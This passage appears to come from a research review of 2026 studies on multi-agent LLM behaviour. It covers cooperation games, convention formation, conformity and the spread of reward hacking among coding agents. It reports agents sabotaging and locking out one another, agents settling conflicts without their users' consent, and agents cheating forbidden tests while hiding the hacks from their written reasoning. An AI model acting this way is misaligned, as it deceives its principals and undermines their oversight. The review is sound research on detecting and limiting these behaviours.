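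*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check whether selection causes agents to improve. Its agents solved arithmetic problems, and bankrupt agents had their instructions replaced with rewritten copies of successful agents' instructions. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a control that replaced agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The rise in the control was not statistically significant, but it was about half as large as the first, and without the control a reader would have credited the first market's whole improvement to selection. The agents in this market don't have to trust one another, but the same control would work in the donor game.

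Newer models rank differently from those tested in 2024. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, then simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini produced the most cooperative populations, although the company's GPT-4o had come last in the donor game. The games differ, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little reason to treat cooperativeness as a lasting trait of one company's models.

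With equal starting numbers and no errors, aggressive strategies took over in 2 to 27% of runs, fewer than the third expected by chance. When they started as two-thirds of the population and a tenth of all moves were flipped at random, they took over in 52 to 77% of runs. That is close to their starting share, so selection no longer reduced their chances much.

Group size also affects whether cooperation spreads. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each choose a model, tell it to act selfishly or for the collective good, and copy users who earn more. When agents played a public goods game in groups of four, 40% of users ended up telling their agents to act for the collective good, and welfare reached 65% of the possible range. In groups of 64, the figures were 11% and 4%. Groups of 64 almost never consist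 entirely of cooperative agents, but groups of four sometimes do, and those agents may earn so much that others copy them.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a June 2026 study by Luis Celiktemel, Vallinder, Hughes and others that supports the same conclusion. Agents' instructions collapsed into defection when selection favoured successful individuals but stayed cooperative when it favoured successful groups. The 2024 donor game also selected successful individuals, so its cooperative Claude societies now look like a special case.

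### Agents with incompatible orders

In the experiments so far, the researchers specified the payoffs. In August 2026, Anthropic set up a less clearly defined conflict. Three copies of one Claude model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. They had four hours and at first did not know about one another.

All the models tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They stopped one another's programs, blocked access to the shared machine and disguised their own activity.

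Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted the outcomes into four kinds. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed on a resolution. The rest never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended by force or were among the dozens still unresolved when time ran out. With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, which fall between these models in age, most episodes settled within two hours.

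These figures record only how each episode ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also take forceful action more quickly.

A truce among the agents was not always good for their users. In many episodes the agents apologised, removed the harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in, which is trustworthy conduct toward both the other agents and the users. In several Mythos 5 episodes, however, the agents held a contest to see which version ran best, and the losers abandoned their assignments. In one of these, an agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The agents kept to their agreement, but the losers' users had not agreed to it. The assignments were incompatible, so at least two had to fail,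 but the users should have decided which. Both kinds of ending count as truces, so the 98% figure does not measure trustworthiness toward users.

Anthropic also let agents talk while playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic attributes this to the tendency of copies of one model to make the same choice in similar situations.

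The same tendency can make agents look more trustworthy than they are. Two copies of a model may both cooperate because they think alike, without either responding to the other. This may have happened in the donor game and the conflict experiment, which both used copies of a single model. It is less likely in CoopEval, which mixed models.

### Recalled from human writing or learned from partners

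Agents that behave well in these experiments may not have learned to do so from each other. The models' training text includes game theorists' advice on the Prisoner's Dilemma and many stories about fairness and revenge, so an agent may be reproducing how such situations usually go in that text.

The experiments by Huynh and colleagues give this objection its best support. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, or 20 per player, there is a set probability that they all lose what they have left. When that probability is zero, contributing only makes the contributor poorer. Copies of four of the five models still contributed between 18 and 37 units on average. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, contributed nothing at zero risk but about 20 units at every other risk level, even those at which the group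 would have done better contributing nothing.

This default may partly reflect the models' guess about what the user wants. Neutral wording changed little, but when the instructions said that only the agent's own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3. Four of the models responded to their partners much more than to the risk. In one set of games, the kind of partner explained 69 to 92% of the variation in their contributions, while the risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%.

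One way to separate recalled from learned conduct is to compare later rounds with the first. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026), two small models showed a clear fixed default, sharing the prize in every round of most 15-round games. CoopEval's recent models defect in one-shot games, so they have no general default of cooperating. But agents in its repeated games are told at the start that another round is likely, and a model could cooperate for that reason before its partner has done anything. In the donor game, Claude's agents began by giving away about half, so only the later rise could have been learned. In the studies by Zúñiga Bolívar and Willis and colleagues, the strategies were complete before play began, their attitudes were set by instruction, and only their frequency changed. Anthropic's conflict experiment provides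 the strongest evidence of learning among these studies, because its agents started with sabotage and moved to a truce after dealing with one another.

Wiping the agents' memory, as in the removal test, would be more direct. Shortening the chain of donations weakened cooperation in the donor game, though the longer chain may simply have given agents more examples of generosity to follow. CoopEval varied the length of its records but had no condition in which agents expected more rounds but saw no history. Anthropic did not report erasing the agents' messages to see whether the truces still formed. *The Memory Curse* (2026), however, reports that longer recall erodes cooperative intent, which suggests that in such cases the model was already cooperative and experience made it less so.

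Unfamiliar games make recall harder, but disguising a familiar game may not prevent it. CoopEval's instructions left out the games' names and labelled the moves with neutral codes, yet in a sample transcript Gemini 3 Flash still recognised a "classic Prisoner's Dilemma". Familiarity does not explain all of CoopEval's results, since agents did better in the unusual simultaneous trust game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the games were repeated. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) varied the chance that each match would end, partly to make memorised play less useful. Huynh and colleagues' zero-risk game goes further by making the familiar answer wrong. The donor game is well known, and Vallinder and Hughes accept that models may have seen some games more often than others in training. Anthropic's programming conflict is less standard, but models may still recall apologies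 and truces, which are common in human writing.

Reinforcement learners trained from scratch, without any human writing, learned to honour trust when they kept the same partner. This shows that interaction can be enough to produce trustworthy behaviour, at least in a simple game. The language-model experiments cannot show this, because every agent in them had already been trained on human writing. They can show at most that interaction changed how a model used that background. The truces in Anthropic's experiment are the clearest example, but even there the agents may have learned from one another only that a conflict existed, and already known how people end one.

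## Experiments on how shared norms form in large groups

To study how a norm forms from nothing, researchers use the naming game, in which agents have to settle on one of several equally good names. A language model may have read how people usually behave in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can't predict from its reading which of ten meaningless letters a group will adopt. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 agents that all used the same model.

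At each step, the program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent then sees its partner's choice and remembers its last five encounters. Its instructions describe a game with one partner and never mention a group, so it has no reason to aim for anything beyond matching its next partner.

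At first most pairs fail, and several letters are about equally popular. Then one becomes more popular than the rest, and soon everyone uses it. Three of the four models reached a shared letter by about round 15, with each round having as many encounters as there are agents. Groups of 200 also converged.

The agents' responses to matches and mismatches produce this result. In tests with only two letters, Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 kept their letter after 99.4% of matches and switched after 97.3% of mismatches. A slightly more common letter therefore matches more often, so more agents keep it and it becomes more common still.

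### A bias that appears only with experience

If the letters are equally good, groups should settle on each equally often. Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference, but all 40 groups settled on M.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the difference to how agents react to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, returned to M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent returned to Q only 45% of the time. By the third encounter, agents were choosing M about 56% of the time, and the matching process then amplified that lead. The effect varied by model. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled on M in 26 of 40 runs, a split that chance could easily produce.

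The researchers call this a collective bias because isolated agents do not show it. More precisely, agents do not show it when they have no history. An evaluator could find the bias in a single agent by giving it many invented histories and comparing its choices.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, did much the same. An agent with two words and a memory of five encounters can be in 1,365 states. The researchers extracted each model's choice probabilities for every state and used them to simulate groups far larger than they could run directly. They tested four models on eleven pairs of words with social meanings.

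Interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. The four models started with nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", but groups running on two of them settled on "her" and groups running on the other two settled on "his".

Group size affected how predictable the outcome was. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the chance that a group would settle on "African" rose with its size:

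| Agents in the group | Chance of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | about 100% |

In a small group, a few chance matches early on can decide which norm wins. In a large group, chance averages out, and the outcome depends on consistent biases in how agents react to their histories. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

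A trial with a few agents can therefore mislead a developer who plans to run thousands. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but the preference reversed in groups of six or more. For two of the word pairs, large Llama groups often failed to settle on one word.

### Overturning an established name

Once a group has agreed on a name, an agent that uses a different one loses points, so the name should be hard to change. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested this by adding committed agents that always used the other letter. The table shows how many it took to convert the whole group.

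| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In a similar experiment with people, about 25% was enough. Some models need less than that and others need more, and for most models the share depends heavily on which letter the group already uses. Llama 3.1 groups that started with everyone on Q abandoned it without outside pressure. The figures for Llama 3 come from only three runs with a shorter memory, so the comparison between models is rough.

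An agent can also have unusual influence without being programmed to resist change. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed a large, a medium and a small model from the same family in groups of 24. Their version awards no points. A speaker says a meaningless five-letter label, and a listener adds it to its memory of the last 20 labels it has heard. Each model began with its memory full of its own label.

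In all seven model families tested, groups most often adopted the most capable model's label. With only two models per group, where chance would give 50%, groups adopted the stronger model's label 81% of the time in the Claude 5 family and 67% in the GPT-5 family. When the researchers mixed three models of similar size from different families, none had a clear advantage.

Their explanation, worked out on the open-weight models, is that an agent tends to output the most common label in its memory more often than that label's share of the memory. This tendency is stronger in larger models, so they stay closer to their original label while the others drift, and their partners keep receiving it. No label was better than another, and the larger models prevailed because they were consistent.

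### Whether the agents only recognised the game

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argued that the naming-game agents might be reproducing research in their training data. They described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most recognised a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move. Many also predicted that play would converge. Barrie and Törnberg added that the simulation code favours a name that has just matched, which would make repetition trivial.

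In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the original researchers report that when they asked the models whether they were facing one player or a population, the models always answered one player. The textbook advice for playing against one player is to keep using the first name that works. But if every agent did that, different pairs would settle on different names and the group would never agree. Agents following this advice would also keep their name once a group had settled on it, yet committed minorities got agents in settled groups to change theirs.

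The reply succeeds on the main point, because an agent cannot work out from the game's rules which name the group will adopt or when to give it up. The result of Minegishi and colleagues also supports the reply, since their groups converged without points or any mention of agreement as a goal. But the models probably already had the habit of repeating what works. By the test of origin, the shared name emerged from interaction, though the readiness to coordinate may have been there from the start.

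### The pull of the majority

In the naming game, an agent learns about the group one partner at a time. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, instead showed each agent what everyone else had chosen. Half the agents started with the label "k" and half with "z". The program picked one agent at a time, listed the others' choices and asked which label it would support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, received no reward and were never told to agree. *Science Advances* published a version of the study in 2026.

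Let m be the balance of opinion, running from −1 if everyone supports the second option to 1 if everyone supports the first. For nearly all the models, the chance that an agent picks the first option closely follows

P(m) = (1 + tanh(bm))/2,

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and b measures the pull of the majority. At b = 0 the agent tosses a coin. The larger b is, the more reliably it joins the larger side. Physicists use the same equation for a magnet whose atoms tend to line up with one another.

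The formula shows why a large group can fail to agree. In a group that is almost unanimous, each agent still dissents with a probability of about e^(−2b), so a group of N agents contains about N × e^(−2b) dissenters at any time. That number falls below one only if b exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most of these models, b also fell as the group grew, so each had a size beyond which full agreement became very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size they tested. The result for 1,000 agents is less certain than those for smaller groups, because in the 2024 version the time to agreement at that size comes from a single GPT-4 Turbo run.

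### How a group gets stuck against its members' leaning

Meaningless labels leave agents nothing to prefer. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with opinions that models do have leanings on. They used nine models and 100 pairs, ranging from "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" to "cats" and "dogs", mostly in groups of 50. The choice rule now has a second number:

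P(m) = (1 + tanh(b(m + h)))/2.

Here h is the model's own leaning, which has the same effect as shifting the balance of opinion among the others by h towards the first option.

The table shows how likely the next agent is to choose option B when b = 2 and agents lean weakly or more strongly towards option A.

| Share of the others on B | Chance of choosing B, h = 0.1 | Chance of choosing B, h = 0.3 |
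|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 94% |
| 90% | 94% | 88% |
| 80% | 88% | 77% |
| 70% | 77% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 50% | 40% | 23% |

Support for B grows whenever the chance of choosing it is higher than its current share. With the weak leaning, the tipping point is near 60% support for B. A group that starts evenly split moves to A, as its members prefer, but a group that starts with 70% on B settles at about 96%.

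With the stronger leaning, the chance of choosing B is below its present share in every row. An agent facing a group that unanimously chooses B would still go along with it 94% of the time. The few that do not make B slightly less common, which makes the next agent slightly less likely to choose it, and this continues until the group has crossed over to A. For b = 2, the pattern changes at h of about 0.27. Below that value, a group can stay stuck on the option its members lean against. In a finite group, a run of chance choices could free it, but this may take extremely long.

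For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the region where a group can stay on the option its agents lean against. The share was about 60% for the Gemini model tested and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. More capable models tended to follow the majority more strongly, which puts more pairs at risk. De Marzo and colleagues checked the prediction by starting groups with 95% of agents on the option they leaned against, using 20 pairs per model and ten runs per pair. The calculated boundary separated the groups that stayed there from those that returned to the option they favoured.

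One of their examples is Gemma 3 27B choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always settled on the first. When 70% of a group started with the second, some runs settled on the first and others on the second. When 90% did, almost all runs stayed with the second. Given "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups of the same model settled on renewable energy whatever the starting split.

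The paper uses "misaligned" only to mean that a stuck group's position is the opposite of the one it would reach from an even split. No one judged which opinion was right, and a preference between cats and dogs hardly has a right answer. A group could also get stuck on a good position that its members lean against.

### After the stubborn agents leave

Outside intervention can push a group past its tipping point. De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them. On the gender question, adding 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 reversed the group's position, and the reversal lasted after they were removed. On energy, the group returned to its original opinion once the stubborn agents were removed, even when there had been 225 of them.

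In the worked case with b = 2 and h = 0.1, the paper's formula implies that about 15 stubborn agents are enough to tip a group of 50 from A to B. Removing them does not undo the change, because each remaining agent now sees a majority for B. Bringing the group back would take about six stubborn supporters of A, fewer than before because the members already lean towards A. For some opinion pairs, stubborn agents making up less than 10% of a group were enough to tip it. The threshold depends on the opinions that agents see, so a few agents that post very often might have the same effect as a larger number of agents that post less.

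The agents in these groups have no memory, so wiping their memories in the removal test would change nothing. Each agent reads a list of the group's current opinions, which reflects the group's history. To remove the influence of peers, an experimenter would have to hide or replace that list.

The evidence that this danger exists is stronger than the evidence about its size. The S-shaped rule held for all five wordings of the instructions that the researchers tried, but some wordings could move an opinion pair across the boundary. The models did little or no reasoning before each answer, and agents that reason longer, or that remember why they held a view, may be harder to tip. The effect of group size is also unsettled. In the 2026 experiment, the pull of the majority stayed the same or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500, whereas it fell for most of the older models in the 2024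 study by De Marzo and colleagues.

### When there is a right answer

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) used factual claims, which have correct answers, unlike names and political opinions. Some were popular myths, such as the claim that goldfish have a three-second memory. In 73,080 controlled exchanges, he measured how eight small open models changed their confidence in a claim after reading a peer's view. He then applied the rules he derived from these measurements to simulated groups of 10,000.

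Some models became slightly more confident in a claim after a typical exchange, whether or not the claim was true. If agents had only averaged their views, the group's average would have stayed where it started. If each round raises average confidence by one percentage point, a group that starts at 20% reaches certainty after 80 rounds. Groups running on four of the eight models ended up confidently believing false claims, and who was connected to whom made almost no difference.

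Unlike the majority pull, this drift can lead a group into error even when most agents did not initially believe the falsehood. The largest of these models has 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, so the result may not apply to them.

### Why a name is easier to keep than a promise

None of these agents could gain by betraying anyone. In the naming game, an agent that departs alone from the shared name loses 50 instead of gaining 100, so self-interest keeps the convention in place. By contrast, in the running example of the trust game, a trustee that departs from a norm of returning half immediately gains 1.5. The opinion experiments have no payoffs, and their agents do not punish dissenters the way the berry-foraging reinforcement learners did.

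De Marzo described the result to the news site ScienceAlert as a basic ingredient of cooperation, not as evidence that agents can work together on complex tasks (Öz, 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*).

Any lesson about trust is therefore an inference. It is most plausible for norms in which agents have little stake, such as how thoroughly they check one another's work. A new reviewer that sees most others approve work after a quick look may do the same, even if it would have checked carefully on its own. Replacing a few reviewers would not help if the rest still saw a careless majority. By the same reasoning, a careful majority could keep new reviewers careful.

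The formula does not yet justify treating the gain from betrayal as a leaning and predicting that a norm of honesty would survive when that gain is small but collapse when it is large. It was fitted to agents that express a view and then forget it, and it gives no way to convert a payoff into a value of h. A betrayed partner can also refuse further dealings, which an outvoted agent in these experiments could not do.

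## Experiments on how rule-breaking spreads between agents

Agents can adopt their group's opinions and names for things without breaking any rule, but they can also copy conduct that their instructions forbid. Most experiments on such copying involve reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. An agent that copies a teammate's hack lets down its principal rather than the teammate, because the principal is told that the work passed.

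Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. Vaid preregistered the design, analysis and predicted range of results for each experiment before it began. The agent total counts an agent once for every round it plays, so the 9,167 agents in the largest experiment were 2,292 distinct agents observed over four rounds. About 80% of the total ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid's results below describe that model unless another is named.

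### A test that correct code fails

Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program failed it. Agents were told not to change or bypass the tests, and to write "ABORT" and explain why if they could not complete the task as specified. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the test or stop and report the fault.

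Agents worked on private copies of the files and could run the tests before submitting. In the team experiments, they could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Most records labelled each submission "accepted" or "rejected". In most experiments, a program assigned these labels by checking only whether the code passed the visible tests, so it accepted cheats and rejected correct solutions.

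Vaid counted cheats with an automatic detector, then had language models read every flagged submission and a tenth of the others. The models were not told which condition each submission came from. They counted a submission as honest if the agent had found a general formula that happened to fit all the visible tests.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
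| An empty team record, and a statement that work passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |

The agents with an empty record had no cheat to copy and knew only how the system awarded its label, but a third of them still broke a rule in their instructions. Cheating can therefore start in a team without a corrupt member. If every agent had an independent 33% chance of cheating, a team of four would have an 80% chance of producing at least one cheat in its first round, and a team of 16 would almost certainly produce one. The true figures are probably lower, because some problems lead to more cheating than others.

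The same clustering could exaggerate the gap between 94% and 4%. When a record comes from live teammates, the agents that see only honest work tend to be working on problems where few agents cheat anyway. Vaid avoided this by planting records that contained a real cheater's code from an earlier experiment, and by changing one feature at a time between conditions. Nearly every agent still copied a planted cheat labelled "accepted", so most of the gap comes from seeing the cheat itself.

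### Permission and method

An accepted cheat could show an agent that the system lets such work through despite the rule. It could also show the agent how to cheat, since it includes working code. To separate these two effects, Vaid kept the code the same and changed only the label.

The results suggest that agents copied a cheat both because the record showed them how to do it and because it seemed to be permitted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", so permission can't be the whole explanation. The label still mattered, since copying was close to universal only when it was "accepted". Another version kept the accepted label but added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. This reduced copying, although agents could still read the method. The 33% who cheated with an empty record are also evidence for permission, since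 nobody had shown them a method.

In those experiments, a program assigned the label. In another, an AI reviewer read each submission and decided whether to accept it. The reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 workers (34%) who then saw the reviewed cheat in the record also cheated. This is a far smaller share than copied an accepted cheat. The estimated effect of seeing the cheat depends on the baseline. The 34% rate is almost five times the rate for agents working alone, but about the same as the rate in a team's first round, when there was nothing to copy.

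Experiments can isolate the effect of permission by using a rule that takes no skill to break. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation covered large purchases, and certified suppliers charged nearly twice as much as the others. Any model can pick the cheaper supplier, so news about a peer doesn't teach it how to break the rule.

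News of punishment had large effects. When enforcement was weak, telling Grok 4.1 Fast that a peer had been fined raised its compliance from 8% to 92%, and the same news raised Gemini 3 Flash's from 12% to 80%. News that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance by less, and the drop was statistically significant in only two of the twelve models (41 points for Nemotron 3 Super and 28 for Grok). The difference may be partly because a model that complies 8% of the time can hardly fall further. Still, news of a peer's escape influenced models much less than an accepted cheat did in Vaid's experiments, which fits the view that the working code mattered in those experiments.

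Seeing a peer fined seems to deter rule-breaking better than being told the penalty. Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when the regulation was worded as a requirement and no penalty was mentioned. Its compliance fell to 34% when Okamoto and colleagues added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400. The stated fine gave the model costs to compare, whereas a peer's fine was a sign that someone was enforcing the rule.

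### How far and how long it spreads

To test whether cheating would spread, Vaid placed one cheater in each network of 256 agents. In some networks the agents sat on a grid, each with six neighbours, and in others the links were random. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The 44% rate is less than half the rate in the small teams. Copying could have been lower because agents on the grid usually saw several honest neighbours beside the cheating one, or because honest agents in some of the networks posted warnings. The comparison between the 44% and the 2% is also weaker evidence than the planted-record experiments, because after the first round the agents' own behaviour determined who had a cheating neighbour.

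A teammate's cheating can still influence agents on a later problem, when the record no longer shows it. In one experiment, agents solved a first problem while shown either a teammate's accepted cheat or an empty record, then solved a second problem in the same conversation with an empty record. On the second problem, 70% of the agents that had seen the cheat cheated, compared with 32% of the others. Most of the first group had presumably cheated on the first problem too, so they may have been repeating their own behaviour more than copying a teammate's.

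When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, earlier exposure made little difference. This is close to the removal test and suggests that the habit depended on the full conversation. In Chen's escape-room game, however, a running summary was enough to carry distrust of a teammate from one game to the next. An agent writing notes for a successor has a reason to record who was unreliable, but perhaps less reason to record that it broke a rule itself.

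In the 256-agent networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. This may not show that cheating fails to persist, because elsewhere about a third of agents cheated on a second problem without having seen any agent cheat. The rate of zero suggests that this problem offered little temptation or that something else in the networks discouraged cheating.

### Warnings from honest agents

Vaid also tested whether an honest teammate could stop the spread. A note beside an accepted cheat in the record did not reduce copying, but a warning in the team chat did when the record had no labels and the agents had not been told what the system accepts. Vaid then varied the place of the warning and the label together, and concluded that a warning worked before the system had accepted the cheat but largely failed afterwards.

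The accepted label seems to settle the argument because it looks like a ruling from the system that enforces the rules, while a teammate's warning is an opinion about what they require. This would also explain why the line about the audit helped, since it reported a later ruling. Vaid suggests that warnings should reach a team before the system accepts the work, but that is hard to arrange where an automatic check gives a result before any teammate has read the code.

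*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found warnings far more effective. The study tested ideas that lead an agent to pass them on, such as a devotion to whales or a belief in the supremacy of AI. One agent in a team of six was given one of these ideas in its instructions and tried to convert the other five while they worked on a shared programming project. Adding a short warning about such ideas to an agent's instructions made it almost immune to them.

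These experiments differed from Vaid's in several ways. The warning came from whoever wrote the agent's instructions, not from a teammate, and it came before any contact with the idea. No system had approved the idea, either. Nobody has yet varied these differences separately, so it is unclear which matters most. The ideas were also easier to recognise as foreign. Harmful ones spread less well than benign ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted the AI-supremacy idea completely. A teammate's cheat, by contrast, is code that solves the problem at hand, and an agent can adopt it without changing any belief.

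### A habit that begins in training

Vaid's experiments used ordinary commercial models, and the cheating arose during the task. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, started with agents that had learned to cheat during training. They further trained four small open models on synthetic documents about how test software works, then used reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, rewarding the models for passing a checker with known flaws. All four learned to exploit such flaws, even though the documents described doing so as misaligned behaviour.

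Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a hack only if it contained one of three known exploits, passed the flawed checker and failed a stricter one. They inspected 400 of these by hand, and all were real hacks. The agents' written reasoning was an unreliable way to detect hacks, because two of the four models almost never mentioned the hack there and the other two hid or disguised it about 30% of the time.

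Two of the trained agents, built on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B, then served as sources. Fourteen models that had not had this training each read three, five or ten of a source's passing submissions before writing their own solution to a different problem. Their instructions described the submissions as team-library solutions that had passed the grader, and did not forbid cheating. The table gives the rates with ten examples. The last column covers only problems where the model's first attempt failed. The model could then revise its code up to eight times.

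| Model | Copied at first attempt, Qwen source | Copied at first attempt, Gemma source | Copied after a failure, Qwen source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 19% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 15% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 12% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 0% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.2% | 1% |

Small models led much stronger ones to cheat. Cheating spread more from the Qwen source than from the Gemma source. Hu and colleagues suggest this was because the Qwen source's hack looked like ordinary supporting code, while the Gemma source's hack had no visible connection with the problem.

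A model that rarely copies hacks from examples may still write them when told how. Llama 3.3 70B almost never copied from examples, but it submitted a hack on 41% of problems when the Qwen source acted as a planner, telling it in words what to write and revising the plan after each failure. With an untrained planner, Llama never submitted a hack, so it apparently needed the method spelled out. Claude Opus 5 submitted a hack on only 2% of problems with the Qwen planner.

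The trained agents also gained influence without spreading their behaviour to other agents. In one experiment, a coordinating agent assigned each task to one of four coders after looking at their past submissions and pass rates. Several coordinators chose the hacking coder more often than an otherwise identical coder without the training. In the reinforcement-learning simulations described earlier, letting agents choose partners by reputation favoured cooperators. Here, reputation recorded only whether work had passed, so choosing by reputation sent more work to the hacking coder.

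### When cheating grows and when it dies out

Hu and colleagues derived a condition for a rare hack to spread. Imagine a chain in which each agent reads k passing submissions from the agent before it, then produces submissions for the agent after it. Let x be the share of hacks among the passing submissions. While hacks are rare, the chance that an agent's k examples include one is about kx. Let θ be the probability that an agent produces a hack after seeing exactly one, and u the probability that it passes the checker when it has seen none. Each attempt then yields a hack with a probability of about kxθ and some other passing submission with a probability of about u, so the next share is roughly

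x(next) = R × x, where R = kθ/u.

Hacking grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. R is the number of hacks that each hack among the examples leads to, after allowing for dilution by other passing work.

Suppose agents read five examples and have a 10% chance of copying a single hack among them. On easy problems, where they pass 80% of the time without hacking, R is (5 × 0.1)/0.8, or about 0.63, and a hack that starts at 1% of submissions falls to about 0.1% after five steps. On hard problems, where they pass only 30% of the time without hacking, R is about 1.67 and the same hack rises to about 13%. The agents are equally willing to cheat in both cases, but the hack spreads on hard problems because it competes with fewer honest solutions.

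The measured chains followed this pattern. On the full set of problems, hacks generally became rarer from one agent to the next. On problems that a model usually failed, they persisted in several chains after the original source had left, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro they became more common. The hacked code in those chains had picked up comments justifying the exploit, which became more frequent and more persuasive at each step. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, Hu and colleagues estimated R at 3.4 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3) when the example contained such comments and below 1 when it did not.

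They then tested the theory by adding correct solutions to what each agent passed on. The formula predicted that hacking would start to decline once correct solutions made up about 53% of the candidates. Hacking grew when none were added, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. This is good evidence that honest work protects a group by crowding out hacked solutions, even if no agent objects to them.

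The condition applies only while a hack is rare, so a hack with R below 1 can still grow if it starts out common. It also assumes that agents never cheat without an example. A third of the agents in Vaid's teams cheated without one in the first round, and in such a population cheating cannot die out completely because new cheats keep appearing.

### Review that filters and review that labels

A reviewer changes the condition if it decides what the next agent sees. If it accepts a hack with probability a and other passing work with probability b, R is multiplied by a/b. With R at 3.4, a reviewer that accepts 90% of other passing work stops the growth of a rare hack only if it accepts fewer than about 26% of hacks. A reviewer that rejects hacks and other passing work at the same rate leaves R unchanged, because a/b is 1.

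Hu and colleagues tested review in teams where the Qwen source did the planning. When coders had to check that their own solution was genuine before submitting it, every model tested produced fewer hacks, though most still produced some. Separate reviewers blocked most hacks. When rejected work was sent back for revision, every reviewer reduced the share of hacks that got through, in several cases to zero or nearly zero. The strictest reviewers also rejected some correct programs.

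Most reviewers were more likely to accept a hack when told that all the tests had passed. The passing result misled them much as the accepted label misled Vaid's agents. A reviewer meant to catch cheats should probably not see the score that the cheats were designed to earn.

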